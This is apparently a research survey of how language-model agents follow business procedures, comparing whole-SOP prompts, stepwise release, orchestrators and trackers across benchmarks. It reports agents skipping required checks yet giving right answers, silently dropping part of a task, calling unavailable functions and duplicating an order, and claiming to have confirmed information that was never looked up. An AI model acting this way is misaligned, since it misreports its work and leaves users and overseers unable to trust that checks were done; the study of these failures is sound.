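Han and colleagues built 300 cases with unfamiliar policies, starting from hidden facts such as whether a request needs live data. A program computed the correct action from those facts, and language models that were not given the answer wrote the policy and the conversation. Some cases came in pairs that differed in one fact. In one pair, a customer asks how her insurance claim is progressing. The model should answer directly if the notes already give the latest status and look it up otherwise.

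Without reasoning, the model chose correctly in 70.7% of the new cases, whether it replied with a single token or JSON. With reasoning, it scored 88.0% with a single token and 85.3% with JSON. For single-token replies, reasoning raised the share of pairs with both cases correct from 36.7% to 80.0%. When the model reasoned only if its first choice had low confidence, which happened in half the cases, it scored 85.7%. This approach missed some errors because the model was often confident in a wrong first choice.

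Han and colleagues then tested whether better training could replace reasoning. They gave some copies of the model extra examples of close decisions, such as whether to answer or call a function, and gave others the same amount of randomly chosen business data. Each score is the average of three training runs, again on the unfamiliar policies:

| Extra training | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
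|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 72.1% | 88.7% |
| Close decisions | 75.2% | 86.9% |

Reasoning added 16.6 points after random training but only 11.7 after training on close decisions. The 4.9-point difference (95% interval 1.7 to 8.1) suggests that reasoning and training on close decisions partly substitute for each other. When other models rewrote the same cases, the difference shrank to 3.4 points and the interval just included zero, so this finding is less certain than the large benefit of reasoning.

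The targeted training also had a narrow effect. In a separate test without reasoning, it raised accuracy by 17.5 and 20.0 points on two of the distinctions it covered, but brought no clear gain on one it left out, whether to refuse a request or pass it to a person. An operator with stable policies could therefore save time by training the model to decide without reasoning, but would need to retrain it or let it reason when the policies changed. The study covers one model and artificial policies, so results may differ with real company documents.

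### Requests that no function covers

A function catalogue limits what a system can do. Grid-Mind's function for testing remedies for a failed connection, for example, accepts only certain voltage-support devices. If an engineer asks whether a new line would solve the problem, the system can refuse or pass the question to a person. It might also make a call that is valid at every step but tests a voltage-support device instead, then report the result as if it answered the question.

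A model that is good at making function calls may still make one when no available function applies. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports how often three small models correctly made no call in such cases. Qwen3-8B did so 91.5% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 79.0% and Mistral-7B 46.0%, even though Llama and Mistral were almost equally accurate when a call was needed (55.5% and 54.5%).

Models may also call functions that are no longer available. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes tests that removed a function needed for the user's request. In 72 of 78 failures the researchers examined, the model xLAM-2-8b called the missing function anyway. In one case, the model tried to buy shares by calling the missing function, then called it again after the test restored it, creating a duplicate order.

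A program can block calls to functions outside the catalogue, but it may not detect when a model leaves out part of a task. When Qwen3-8B was asked to refuel a car and start the engine but had no refuelling function, it started the engine and never mentioned the fuel. Yet the same model correctly asked how much fuel to add when it had the function but the user had not given an amount.

More capable models also struggle to recognise when they should not act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline the other or ask for clarification, because of problems such as missing tools, conflicting instructions or newly discovered risks. The agent has to get both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of pairs, and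 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%.

Adding an option to pass the case to a person can help when a request fits no function, but only if the model chooses it. A more complete list of functions can help too. In *Learning to Formalize* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model controlled a simulated robot by choosing from a list of movements. It completed 11% of tasks with a generic list and 46.5% when another model proposed movements suited to the situation. Those proposals make the system more flexible, but they also reintroduce a step that can go wrong.

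Some agents in Liu and colleagues' tests cancelled a customer's flight, found no suitable replacement and only then said, correctly, that they could not rebook it. A program could block the cancellation until the agent has found another seat, but only if the designer thought to include that rule.

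## Releasing a written procedure one step at a time

Many organisations have already written down rules of this kind as standard operating procedures (SOPs), which are instructions for recurring tasks such as registering a patient or vetting a business customer. A designer can put the whole SOP in the prompt and let the model work through it, or have a program release one step at a time. Schabert and Peters compared the two and found that releasing one step at a time made models follow the procedure more often but led three of the four models to give fewer right answers.

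### Tasks, tools and correct results in SOP-Bench

Their tasks came from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of more than 2,000 tasks built from standard operating procedures (SOPs) in 12 areas of business. Specialists drafted each SOP. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then refined the draft and generated the test cases and tools, and the specialists checked its work.

A task is one case to process, such as one new patient. A tool returns an answer stored with the case instead of contacting a real insurer or pharmacy. A result is correct if it matches the stored result.

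In the patient-intake SOP, the agent has six tools. One sample patient is a 58-year-old former smoker who drinks occasionally and exercises once or twice a week. The SOP gives one point for each of these habits, so his lifestyle score is 3. Other steps check his insurance, prescription cover and pharmacy. His insurance is invalid, so the correct outcome is a failed registration. The agent must also report the results of the individual checks.

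Nandi and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with simple agents, which had the whole SOP in the prompt. The best average was 72.4%, from Claude 4 Opus in a ReAct loop. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 63.3% in the same loop. Claude 4 Opus marked about 99% or more of the tasks in every domain as complete, so nearly all its failures were wrong results on tasks it had marked complete.

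Difficulty varied widely between domains. Several models got every patient-intake case right, but the best score on "know your business" was 58%. In that procedure, the agent checks a company's registration, licences, tax identity and owners, then approves it or passes the case to a person. In some domains, part of the difficulty was choosing among tools. To label driving videos, the agent had 26 tools but needed only six. When Nandi and colleagues removed the other 20, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score rose from 20.8% to 37%.

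### One procedure, delivered in two ways

Schabert and Peters rewrote the SOPs more precisely and gave models the same rewritten text in both versions of the experiment. In the whole-SOP version, the prompt contained the full SOP. In the stepwise version, the model could not see later steps. It called a function named run_sop to get the first step, carried out that step with the benchmark's tools, then called run_sop again with a report of what it had done to get the next one.

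*An MCP server for guiding users through Standard Operating Procedures* (sop-mcp) describes a public server that has the same run_sop call and also lets the model read a full SOP before starting. A company that wants to keep later steps hidden would have to turn that feature off.

The experiment ran 15,475 trials across 13 domains with four open-weight models: the small Ministral 3 8B, the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5, and Kimi K2.5, which the researchers consider the most capable. Each model attempted each task once per version. The main analysis pools 12 of the domains and leaves out video labelling, because its many branches made adherence too hard to measure.

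### How grounded accuracy changes the verdict

To decide whether a trial followed the procedure, Schabert and Peters compared the tools that the model called with those that the task should have needed. If C is the set of tools it called and N the set of expected tools, then:

coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|

A trial counts as adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5. If a case needs six tools, calling any three is enough. Accuracy then splits into two parts:

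raw accuracy = grounded accuracy + ungrounded accuracy

The ungrounded part is the share of all trials that were correct but not adherent.

A preliminary study with DeepSeek V3.2 shows how much the choice of measure matters. These are averages over 12 domains:

| SOP given to DeepSeek | Raw accuracy | Grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, whole | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Original with added tool information, whole | 61.5% | 61.2% |
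| Rewritten, whole | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Rewritten, stepwise | 78.0% | 77.8% |

Raw accuracy was 4.6 points lower when the model received the rewritten SOP one step at a time than when it received the whole SOP at once. But 4.2 of the 82.6 points for the whole SOP came from trials in which the model called fewer than half the expected tools. Stepwise release had almost no such trials, so the gap in grounded accuracy, which doesn't count them as correct, was only 0.6 points.

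A company that only needs the right answer would therefore prefer the whole SOP, while one that must be able to show its checks would find the whole SOP and stepwise release about equally accurate. The main experiment, which pooled all trials instead of averaging the domains, gave similar results for DeepSeek. Raw accuracy fell by 2.5 points with stepwise release and grounded accuracy rose by 0.4 points, though that rise could easily be chance.

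### Precise wording made the larger difference

The same table shows separate results for rewriting the SOP and for releasing it in steps. Rewriting raised DeepSeek's raw accuracy by 21.8 points and its grounded accuracy by 17.8, and then releasing the SOP in steps added nothing to either.

The rewritten SOPs use the keywords of RFC 2119, a 1997 internet standard that distinguishes what a system MUST do from what it SHOULD or MAY do. Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs* recommends these keywords for controlling agents precisely "without rigid scripting". But when Schabert and Peters added only the keywords in early experiments, results barely changed.

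The useful rewriting also named the exact tool and arguments for each step, gave thresholds for decisions and covered unusual cases. For instance, "calculate the safety data sheet score" became an instruction to call a particular function. The original patient-intake SOP has gaps of this kind. For example, it includes a check that the lifestyle risk is "within parameters" but doesn't define the parameters.

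So the gain came at least partly from information that the rewritten SOPs contained and the originals lacked, much as Milsom's detailed briefs included the locations of the agent's files. Attaching general information about the tools to the original SOP added only 0.7 points, which suggests that the information has to appear at the step where the model needs it.

The gain could be smaller elsewhere for several reasons. During pilot runs, the researchers fixed wrong tool names and faulty branching in four domains, using some of the tasks they later used for the evaluation. They measured the effect of rewriting on only one model. They also never released an original SOP one step at a time, so it is unknown whether doing so would help more when the instructions are vague.

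*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) provides some support from a different kind of work. It reports that clarifying the task and the criteria for success made agents that operate a computer succeed more often over repeated runs.

A drawback of the more precise SOP was that the share of DeepSeek's correct answers from trials in which it skipped most of the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. Schabert and Peters suggest that the clearer rules let the model infer an answer without calling the tools.

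### Results for four models

In the main experiment, both versions used the rewritten SOPs. The arrows run from the whole SOP to stepwise release:

| Model | Adherence | Grounded accuracy | Change in raw accuracy | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points | $0.004 → $0.010 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points | $0.023 → $0.058 |
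| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points | $0.021 → $0.045 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points | $0.021 → $0.044 |

Adherence rose for every model. Correct answers without the procedure behind them fell from between 2.1% and 4.5% of all trials to 0.2–0.3%.

Only Ministral clearly gained in grounded accuracy, by 6.5 points. About two-thirds of this gain came from answers shifting from ungrounded to grounded. Its raw accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Schabert and Peters argue that a small model struggles to reconstruct a long procedure from a prompt and does better when it receives one short instruction at a time.

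Much of that gain comes from one domain, traffic spoofing, where the SOP is for investigating advertising partners who fake their website traffic. Ministral's grounded accuracy there rose from 6% to 64%. Its average gain across all 12 domains, weighted equally, is about 6 points, but only about 1.4 without traffic spoofing. It gained between 7 and 21 points in five of the other domains and lost 16 and 22 points in two. A company therefore can't assume that stepwise release of its own procedure will help a small model.

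The three larger models all lost raw accuracy, partly because they stopped taking shortcuts that had often led to the right answer. Accuracy among adherent trials also fell, by 9.6 points for DeepSeek, for example. The researchers attribute this drop to cases that a model used to abandon or shortcut, which tend to be harder and now counted as adherent. That change would lower accuracy within the adherent group without changing the total number of right answers. Since that total fell too, stepwise release must also have turned some right answers into wrong ones.

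Stepwise release cost more mainly because the model had to reread the growing conversation at every step. Kimi's average time rose from 37 to 81 seconds. Caching the repeated text would cut the extra cost, but the researchers did not do this.

They suggest that Ministral with stepwise release could be an economical choice, at about 1.5 cents per grounded answer. Kimi with stepwise release costs 3.5 times as much. But Kimi with the whole SOP costs about 2.5 cents and is 18 points more accurate, so the saving from using Ministral is small if a wrong decision is expensive.

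Stepwise release also made the order of tool calls more uniform. The share of adherent trials that used the most common sequence of calls in their domain rose from 65% to 78% for DeepSeek and from 70% to 77% for GLM. The gains of about 5 points for Kimi and Ministral could be due to chance, and the number of different sequences that Ministral used grew by about half. Because each task ran only once per version, these figures measure consistency across different cases and can't show whether a model would handle the same case the same way twice.

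### What adherence measures

The gain in adherence depends partly on the lenient threshold. If a trial must call every expected tool, stepwise release lowers GLM's adherence from 87% to 84% and Kimi's from 89% to 83%. The researchers argue that this stricter test is unreliable because SOP-Bench does not list the tools each case needs. When they inferred the list from successful trials with either the whole SOP or stepwise release, the other method looked worse. The drop in ungrounded answers held under every definition they tried for Ministral, but not for the larger models.

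Part of the effect also follows from the design. A model that cannot get step 4 without reporting on step 3 will probably do more of the steps than one that can answer at any time. The server checks only that a report has arrived, so a model could invent one. Even so, the models mostly did the work, though this finding is less surprising than the size of the change might suggest.

The experiment cannot show which part of stepwise release was responsible for the high adherence. The model reads a shorter instruction at each step, cannot see or skip ahead, and receives some extra advice, such as treating an empty tool reply as a success. Schabert and Peters propose a version that presents one step at a time but lets the model open any other step. If adherence stayed high, short instructions would be enough, and models could keep the ability to look ahead.

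A more basic problem is that coverage counts only the names of tools, not the order of the calls, the arguments or whether the model used the results. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) ran small models on SOP-Bench's patient-intake tasks. The model is supposed to look up the patient's insurance and other details, then pass the results to the registration tool. In 68% of Qwen3-8B's successful runs and 48% of Llama 3.1 8B's, the model passed on something that did not match what it had looked up.

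The benchmark still marked these runs as correct, because the registration tool returns the stored answer whatever inputs it receives. At a real clinic, the same call could register a patient whose insurance is invalid. Schabert and Peters' measure would also count such a run as adherent if it called enough of the right tools. They used different models, so we don't know how often this happened in their experiment, but their adherence figures are best read as an upper limit on how often the models carried out the procedure properly.

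### Right answers that skipped the checks

Bypassing was most common in the know-your-business domain. Each model attempted 90 cases per version, and "bypassed" means that it called fewer than half the expected tools:

| Model | Whole SOP: correct | Of these, bypassed | Stepwise: correct | Of these, bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 (49%) | 35 | 0 |
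| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 (48%) | 54 | 0 |

Given the whole SOP, DeepSeek seems to do far better than the best original baseline, which scored 58%, but it skipped most of the checks in half of the cases it got right. This domain has few possible outcomes, so a model can often pick the right one from the details in the request alone. A bank that has to prove it checked a company's owners could not rely on an answer reached this way, and neither could anyone dealing with a fraudster whose application looked normal.

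Releasing the steps one at a time almost eliminated the bypassing, but it did not always replace the shortcuts with properly supported answers. Kimi's correct answers that also followed the procedure rose from 37 to 54. DeepSeek's went from 37 to 35, while its total number of correct answers fell by more than half. So when DeepSeek did most of the checks, it usually reached the wrong decision. It may have misread the results, or the tools and the answer key may disagree in some cases. We can't tell which from the published figures.

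*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) also found violations in runs that a benchmark had scored as successes. It audited runs of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, and between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation. The paper's definition of a violation is much broader than a skipped check, and includes misstating the policy, inventing a detail such as a price and leaving a customer's question unanswered. GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own.

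### Procedures that branch

Stepwise release did the most harm in domains with complicated decisions. In video classification, where the agent decides whether to remove, escalate or label a video, average grounded accuracy fell by 21.6 points. GLM's fell from 84% to 53%.

Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to the model's inability to look ahead. At the refund desk, for example, step 4 of the SOP might describe how to issue a return, and step 6 might limit each order to one return or exchange. A model that has read the whole SOP can ask the customer which she prefers. If it has seen only the first four steps, it will issue the return and read the rule too late to offer an exchange.

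Two SOPs for detecting abuse of referral rewards provide a rough test of this explanation. The simpler one has three tools and three possible outcomes, and scores on it fell by 6.4 points on average when its steps were released one at a time. The other also covers the account's history and the timing of its activity, and has six tools and seven possible penalties. Scores on that one fell by 14.0 points. This fits the explanation, although the second SOP is also longer and requires more calculation.

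Some of the loss in video classification may come from how adherence was measured. For that domain and customer service, the researchers had to estimate which tools each case needed from successful whole-SOP trials, so a stepwise trial that reached the right answer by another route could count as non-adherent. Without these two domains, grounded accuracy rose by 8.8 points for Ministral and 5.0 for DeepSeek, and barely changed for the other two models. These figures are probably too favourable, because they exclude the domain where stepwise release did worst.

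A model can still take the wrong branch when it sees the whole procedure. *SOP-Maze* (2025), a test built from complicated business SOPs, lists three main kinds of error that models made: "route blindness", calculation errors and fragility in conversation.

Another solution is for the program to choose the branch. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond IVR* on 703 simulated customer-service conversations about online orders, loans and telecoms. They drew each standard operating procedure (SOP) as a flowchart. In one version, the prompt contained the entire flowchart as if-then rules. In the other, the model received only the current step and its tools. After each function call, the program read the result, applied the SOP's conditions and moved the model to the next step. For example, if a credit check returned an acceptable risk, the program would select the loan-decision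 step.

The score was stricter than Schabert and Peters' measure of adherence. A conversation scored zero if any call was missing, unnecessary or out of order. Otherwise, its score was the share of arguments that were correct. The orchestrator raised GPT-4o's score from 0.564 to 0.717 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.437 to 0.649, so GPT-4o-mini with the orchestrator did better than GPT-4o without it.

The gains came entirely from conversations in which something went wrong, as GPT-4o's scores show:

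| Situation | Whole SOP | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A function fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer lacks some information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

When given the whole SOP at once, the model often continued after a failed call or without a detail it needed. The orchestrator held it at the current step. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score also rose from 0.234 to 0.504 when nothing went wrong. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may stop on their own more often. The score measures only whether the model made the prescribed calls. Not every test on conversations has favoured this kind of control.

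A program can also enforce rules while letting the agent choose any call they allow. Anand and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 translate written procedures into formal rules. A program then checks each call the agent proposes. If the agent tries to book a flight before checking the distance, the program blocks the booking and returns the text of the rule and the call that should come first.

On tasks adapted from a successor to τ-bench, this raised GPT-5.4 mini's pass^5, the chance that all five runs of a task succeed, from 21% to 40% in retail and from 34% to 61% in airline tasks. The same kind of rule also stopped the mismatched registrations in patient intake. But models can make mistakes when translating a procedure into formal rules, and weaker models often produced rules that helped less. Other systems turn an SOP into a complete workflow before any case arrives.

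### Faithful execution of a faulty procedure

A model that sees only the current step is also unlikely to notice errors in the procedure. In pilot runs on the customer-service SOP, stepwise release scored 14 points lower than giving the model the whole SOP. Using the records of each step, Schabert and Peters traced the problem to steps 9 and 10, which contained a decision tree for marking a case as resolved or escalating it to a person. The conditions for escalation came first, so the model matched those and never considered whether the case was already resolved.

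The researchers gave the records of the failed steps to another agent, whose job was to improve the SOP. Within a minute it moved the test for resolved cases to the front, and the gap shrank to 4 points. These came from a separate fault in step 9. If the whole SOP had been in the prompt, they would have had only a list of wrong answers and long conversations to search.

This helps an organisation that expects to revise its procedures, but it also biased the comparison in favour of stepwise release. A designer could also give the model the whole SOP and ask it to write a report after each step, which would produce similar records.

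A fault in a tool can be harder to spot than one in the procedure's text. The researchers left a 14th domain, warehouse inspection, out of the experiment because its barcode tool was broken. The tool reported a match whenever the order number was even, without comparing the barcodes. Its result was wrong in 62 of 150 cases according to the answer key, so an agent that relied on it could score at most 58.7%.

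In the preliminary study, DeepSeek scored 45% on this domain with stepwise release and 57% with the whole SOP. With stepwise release, it called the tool and acted on the false result. With the whole SOP, it ignored the tool and read the correct value from the case data, where the benchmark's designers had left it. Skipping the tool gave better answers here but hid the tool's fault, which the researchers found only by examining the step records.

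## Steering a conversation through a flowchart

When a procedure branches, a program that gives a model one step at a time also has to choose the next step. In a loan application, it can often use the result of a credit check. In a conversation, the choice usually depends on what the customer has just said, so many systems use a second model call to make it. An April 2026 comparison found that this arrangement failed more often than putting the whole flowchart in the prompt.

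### An insurance claim as a graph

The comparison comes from Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They describe a procedure as a graph:

F = (N, E, n₀, T, D)

Each node in the set N is a turn for the agent or the customer. The edges in the set E are arrows between nodes and can carry conditions such as "information complete". The conversation starts at n₀ and stops at one of the end states in T, such as success, the customer leaving or a handover to a person. D is the set of decision hubs, which are agent nodes with several outgoing edges.

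Their insurance procedure has 55 nodes and six decision hubs. In one scenario, a customer called David has hit a deer at night. The repair estimate is $3,951, and he must pay the first $750 himself. His claim should go through five phases:

1. **Intake.** David says he wants to claim for his car, so the conversation takes the branch for car claims.
2. **Information.** The agent asks for his policy number and what happened. If something is missing, an edge leads back to another question.
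3. **Coverage.** The agent works out whether the policy covers a collision with a deer and whether any exclusion applies.
4. **Settlement.** If the claim is covered in full, the offer should be $3,201. If David objects, the conversation loops through counter-offers.
5. **Resolution.** The agent explains what happens next, and the conversation reaches an end state.

A companion paper, *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026), counts 2,381 routes without loops through what appears to be the same flowchart.

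### Who chooses the branch

In one version of the experiment, Dennis and colleagues built an orchestrator that tracked the current node, using LangGraph, a popular framework for such systems. At each agent node, the orchestrator inserted that node's instructions into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation) and called the model for a reply. At a decision hub, it made an extra call to have the model choose an edge based on the conversation.

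In the other version, the system prompt contained the whole flowchart as text, about 4,000 tokens for the insurance flowchart. The model worked out its place in it and needed only one call per reply.

A model therefore chose the branch in both versions. At one hub in the travel-booking procedure, the choices include "missing info", "needs clarification" and "info complete". If a customer wants to travel "when it's warm", a model has to decide whether that is precise enough. The orchestrator then enforces the choice, even if it is wrong. In the orchestrator that Balaji and colleagues tested, by contrast, ordinary code chose the branch from the results of function calls.

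### Results in three domains

Dennis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both versions and ran 200 simulated conversations per version in each domain. Calls, tokens and cost are averages per conversation:

| Procedure | Version | Failed | Calls | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 nodes) | Orchestrator | 24.0% | 10.8 | 17,645 | $0.077 |
| | Whole flowchart | 11.5% | 8.7 | 27,687 | $0.103 |
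| Zoom support (14 nodes) | Orchestrator | 9.0% | 9.4 | 12,517 | $0.054 |
| | Whole flowchart | 0.5% | 6.9 | 21,429 | $0.076 |
| Insurance claims (55 nodes) | Orchestrator | 17.0% | 17.3 | 42,876 | $0.174 |
| | Whole flowchart | 5.0% | 10.0 | 68,132 | $0.223 |

Across the three domains, 100 of 600 conversations failed with the orchestrator, and 34 of 600 failed with the whole flowchart in the prompt. The whole-flowchart version made fewer calls but cost about 30–40% more, because every call included the entire procedure.

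### How the orchestrated conversations failed

One wrong branch can make every later step wrong. If the routing call misclassifies an insurance claim at intake, the agent asks the wrong questions, applies the wrong coverage rules and leaves the claim unresolved. The call counts suggest that an insurance conversation needed three or four routing decisions on average. If any wrong branch made the conversation fail, an error rate of about 5% per decision would be enough to produce the 17% failure rate.

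Other conversations repeated steps. David's orchestrated conversation moved to a coverage node whose instructions made the agent ask for details he had already given, and it never reached a settlement. In travel booking, some conversations went back and forth between assessing the request and gathering information, and others moved to an end state too early.

A node's instructions can also conflict with what the customer says. For example, the current node may tell the model to present trips to Spain when the customer now wants to go to Portugal. A model that can see the whole flowchart can return to the assessment step, but one that sees only the current node must ignore either its instructions or the customer's new request.

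Dennis and colleagues also report that the orchestrator lost details, but their example is unconvincing. A simulated customer wants a nine-day trip to Spain for four friends with a budget of €2,600. The orchestrated agent treats this as the total, and the customer objects that it is per person. The researchers attribute the error to information lost between nodes. But in the transcript, the customer had never said the budget was per person before she objected, and she had just written "€2600 total for 4 people". She contradicted herself, so the example doesn't show that the agent lost information.

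The Zoom example has a similar problem. Both agents told a customer with a silent microphone to check the Mac's privacy settings. In one conversation the browser lacked permission to use the microphone, and granting it fixed the fault. In the orchestrated agent's conversation, the customer replied that the browser already had permission, so that agent faced a different and probably harder fault.

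The failure counts are better evidence than these pairs of transcripts, since inconsistencies in the simulated customers should affect both versions.

### What the judges could see

Another copy of Claude Sonnet scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria. A conversation failed if it scored 3 or less for "task success", which meant following the procedure through to an end state. This criterion is closer to process adherence than to accuracy. Each version handled each scenario only once, so the study does not measure consistency across repeated runs.

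The whole flowchart scored higher than the orchestrator in all 15 comparisons (five criteria in three domains). GPT-4.1 then judged all 1,200 conversations again, because Claude, the first judge, might prefer Claude's unconstrained writing. GPT-4.1 significantly favoured the whole flowchart in 11 comparisons and the orchestrator in none. The advantages in task success, accurate use of the customer's information and consistency within a conversation held in every domain.

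The flowchart version's advantage in naturalness almost disappeared when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Claude had given it 5.00 in each domain and the orchestrator 4.58 to 4.84, but GPT-4.1 scored both close to 4.0. The judges also disagreed about how well the agents handled changes and ambiguity. The instructions capped this score at 3 for conversations with no challenging moments. Claude seems to have largely ignored the cap, since it gave the flowchart version an average of 5.00 on Zoom support. GPT-4.1 gave the flowchart version 3.44 there, slightly below the orchestrator's 3.49.

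Neither judge checked whether the agents had taken the required actions, and the agents had no external tools for taking them. In the flowchart version, David's agent said it had "confirmed your information", although the experiment involved no policy database. A real insurer would need to know whether anyone had looked up the policy, but a fluent conversation that skipped the lookup could score 5 here.

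The study also tested only one framework, with one set of node instructions. Dennis and colleagues expect other frameworks to fail in similar ways because they share its basic design. But their orchestrator both tracked the model's position and hid the rest of the procedure, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the harm. They limit their claim to capable models in conversations that follow a defined procedure, and say that orchestration may still help with smaller models or tasks that use external tools.

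### Adding a tracker without hiding the procedure

No one appears to have repeated the experiment directly. The closest test is *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which separates tracking from hiding. It used GPT 5.4 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Agents in τ²-bench call functions, and their score depends partly on the final state of a database.

The tracker is a separate model call that runs before each of the agent's replies to the customer. It reads the written policy, the flowchart, the conversation and a saved record of how far each request has got, then advises the agent to do the first unfinished step. The agent keeps its usual policy and tools. If it tries to change a customer's record too early, a program blocks the first attempt and requests a correction from the tracker. A second attempt in the same turn would go through, so most of the control is advisory.

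These are the results for pass^4, the chance that all four runs of a task succeed:

| Domain | Agent alone | Flowchart in agent's prompt | Tracker without flowchart | Tracker with flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.620 |
| Retail (40 tasks) | 0.575 | 0.350 | 0.575 | 0.725 |
| Telecoms (40 tasks) | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.675 |

Here the flowchart helped little when the agent followed it without the tracker, and it apparently hurt in retail. In telecoms, neither the flowchart nor the tracker helped much without the other. The retail gain from using both may be partly luck, because pass^4 rose only from 0.596 to 0.614 on the full set of 114 retail tasks. The telecoms gain remained large on the full set, where pass^4 rose from 0.193 to 0.614.

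Kang and colleagues also checked the order of steps in telecoms, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it. With the tracker, 56.2% of runs reached the right outcome and passed every check that applied, compared with 17.5% for the agent alone.

The tracker can still misjudge a conversation. In a separate audit of 18 failures, the researchers traced ten to the tracker sending the customer to a person too soon. The tracker also added $0.34 to $0.56 per task to the agent's own cost, and conversations took about five and a half times as long. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra computation.

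### Why the results can differ

The two studies test different tasks. In the insurance test, an agent had to keep a conversation coherent until it reached an ending. In telecoms, it had to guide a customer through a long series of checks and repairs, and the database recorded whether the changes to the account were correct. Kang and colleagues count 54% of the telecoms requirements as dependent on the order of steps, compared with about 4–5% in airline and retail. Their tracker could also require evidence from a function's result, while the insurance orchestrator could use only the conversation.

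The model's ability matters too. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) built a controller for the same telecoms benchmark, and it can usually choose the next step without a model. Simple rules turn each message into a few facts, such as the kind of problem and whether it is fixed yet. The controller then follows an order of checks calculated in advance. Within each stage, it starts with the fault that is most likely relative to the number of customer turns needed to check for it. If the rules do not determine the reply, the model writes it.

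Of 114 tasks, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 31 alone, 69 with the controller's checklist in its prompt, and 99 when the prompt also contained the exact wording of the controller's messages. It solved 102 when the controller carried out the steps itself. A sufficiently detailed prompt could therefore provide much of the accuracy, but the prompt versions still needed about 20 calls per conversation, compared with five for the controller.

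Claude Opus 5.5 solved 111 of the tasks alone, with the benchmark's policy and troubleshooting guide in its prompt, and 113 with the controller, a negligible difference. The controller cut its calls per conversation from 17.0 to 0.61. Across three such tests, its cost per conversation fell from $0.43–0.49 to about one or two cents. These results support Dennis and colleagues' view that capable models can follow a procedure from the prompt. They also show that a program can take over most of the steps without lowering accuracy, at least with simulated customers and a workflow whose states recur.

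Another study suggests that telling a model the current stage of a conversation helps even when the model chooses what to do next. *Accounting for Irregular State Transitions through Belief Estimation in Online Medical Consultation* (2026) gave ten models the true stage of a consultation and let them decide how to proceed. Their scores on a measure of shared wording with reference replies rose by an average of 10.75 points. In practice, a system would have to infer the stage and would sometimes get it wrong. Similar wording also does not guarantee good medical advice.

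### Customers who depart from the procedure

A flowchart needs an edge for every departure it allows from the planned sequence. If a patient can interrupt a hospital booking at any point to ask about an illness, the designer has to add a route out of each step and back to it.

*FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists prerequisites instead. The agent can check a department only after checking the hospital, and can book only after finding a free appointment. Within these limits, it chooses its own next action. It can run the hospital check again if the patient switches hospitals, and it can answer unrelated questions at any time. Before each action, a program gives the model a list of the steps that are not yet available. After the model chooses an action, the program rejects it if any prerequisites are missing. The agent cannot announce the result of a booking it has not made, even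 if the patient demands one.

They tested this with simulated users who changed their request, jumped between steps or avoided the agent's questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o achieved the user's main goals, first with users who kept to the procedure and then with users who departed from it:

| Test data | Procedure in the prompt | FlowAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own | 62.5% → 18.0% | 67.7% → 32.0% |
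| STAR | 40.2% → 4.6% | 42.8% → 10.2% |
| SGD | 34.6% → 3.3% | 32.8% → 7.2% |

FlowAgent's success rate more than halved on every dataset, although Shi and colleagues describe the decline as slight. With difficult users, it still did better than the prompt. In a further test, removing both kinds of control lowered its success rate by 9 to 14 points, so the way it writes down the procedure does not explain the whole advantage. GPT-4o is now an old model. When Kang and colleagues ran FlowAgent with GPT 5.4 on the 40 telecoms tasks, it scored 0.350 on pass^4, compared with 0.250 for the agent alone and 0.675 for their tracker.

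Their tracker also keeps a separate position for each open request and drops requests the customer abandons. This would help with the refund customer who asks for both a return and an exchange, although the policy would still have to cover the conflict between the two. The tracker also offers some protection against dishonest customers, because it accepts claims about eligibility only if a function's result confirms them. In 20 airline tasks where simulated customers lied to get forbidden changes, the customers succeeded in 8.7% of attempts with the tracker and 20.0% without it.

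Vatsa and Eiers pass unexpected messages to the model. If a customer asks where to find a phone setting, the model answers with access to the whole conversation, and the controller then resumes the checks. The controller also stops the model from transferring the customer to a person while useful checks remain, but allows the transfer after three attempts. On 60 tasks that each included a type of fault missing from the training data, the share that Qwen3.8-27B solved in all three attempts rose from 40.0% to 93.3%. The troubleshooting guide already listed a check for each of these faults, so a problem with no check in the guide would be a harder test.

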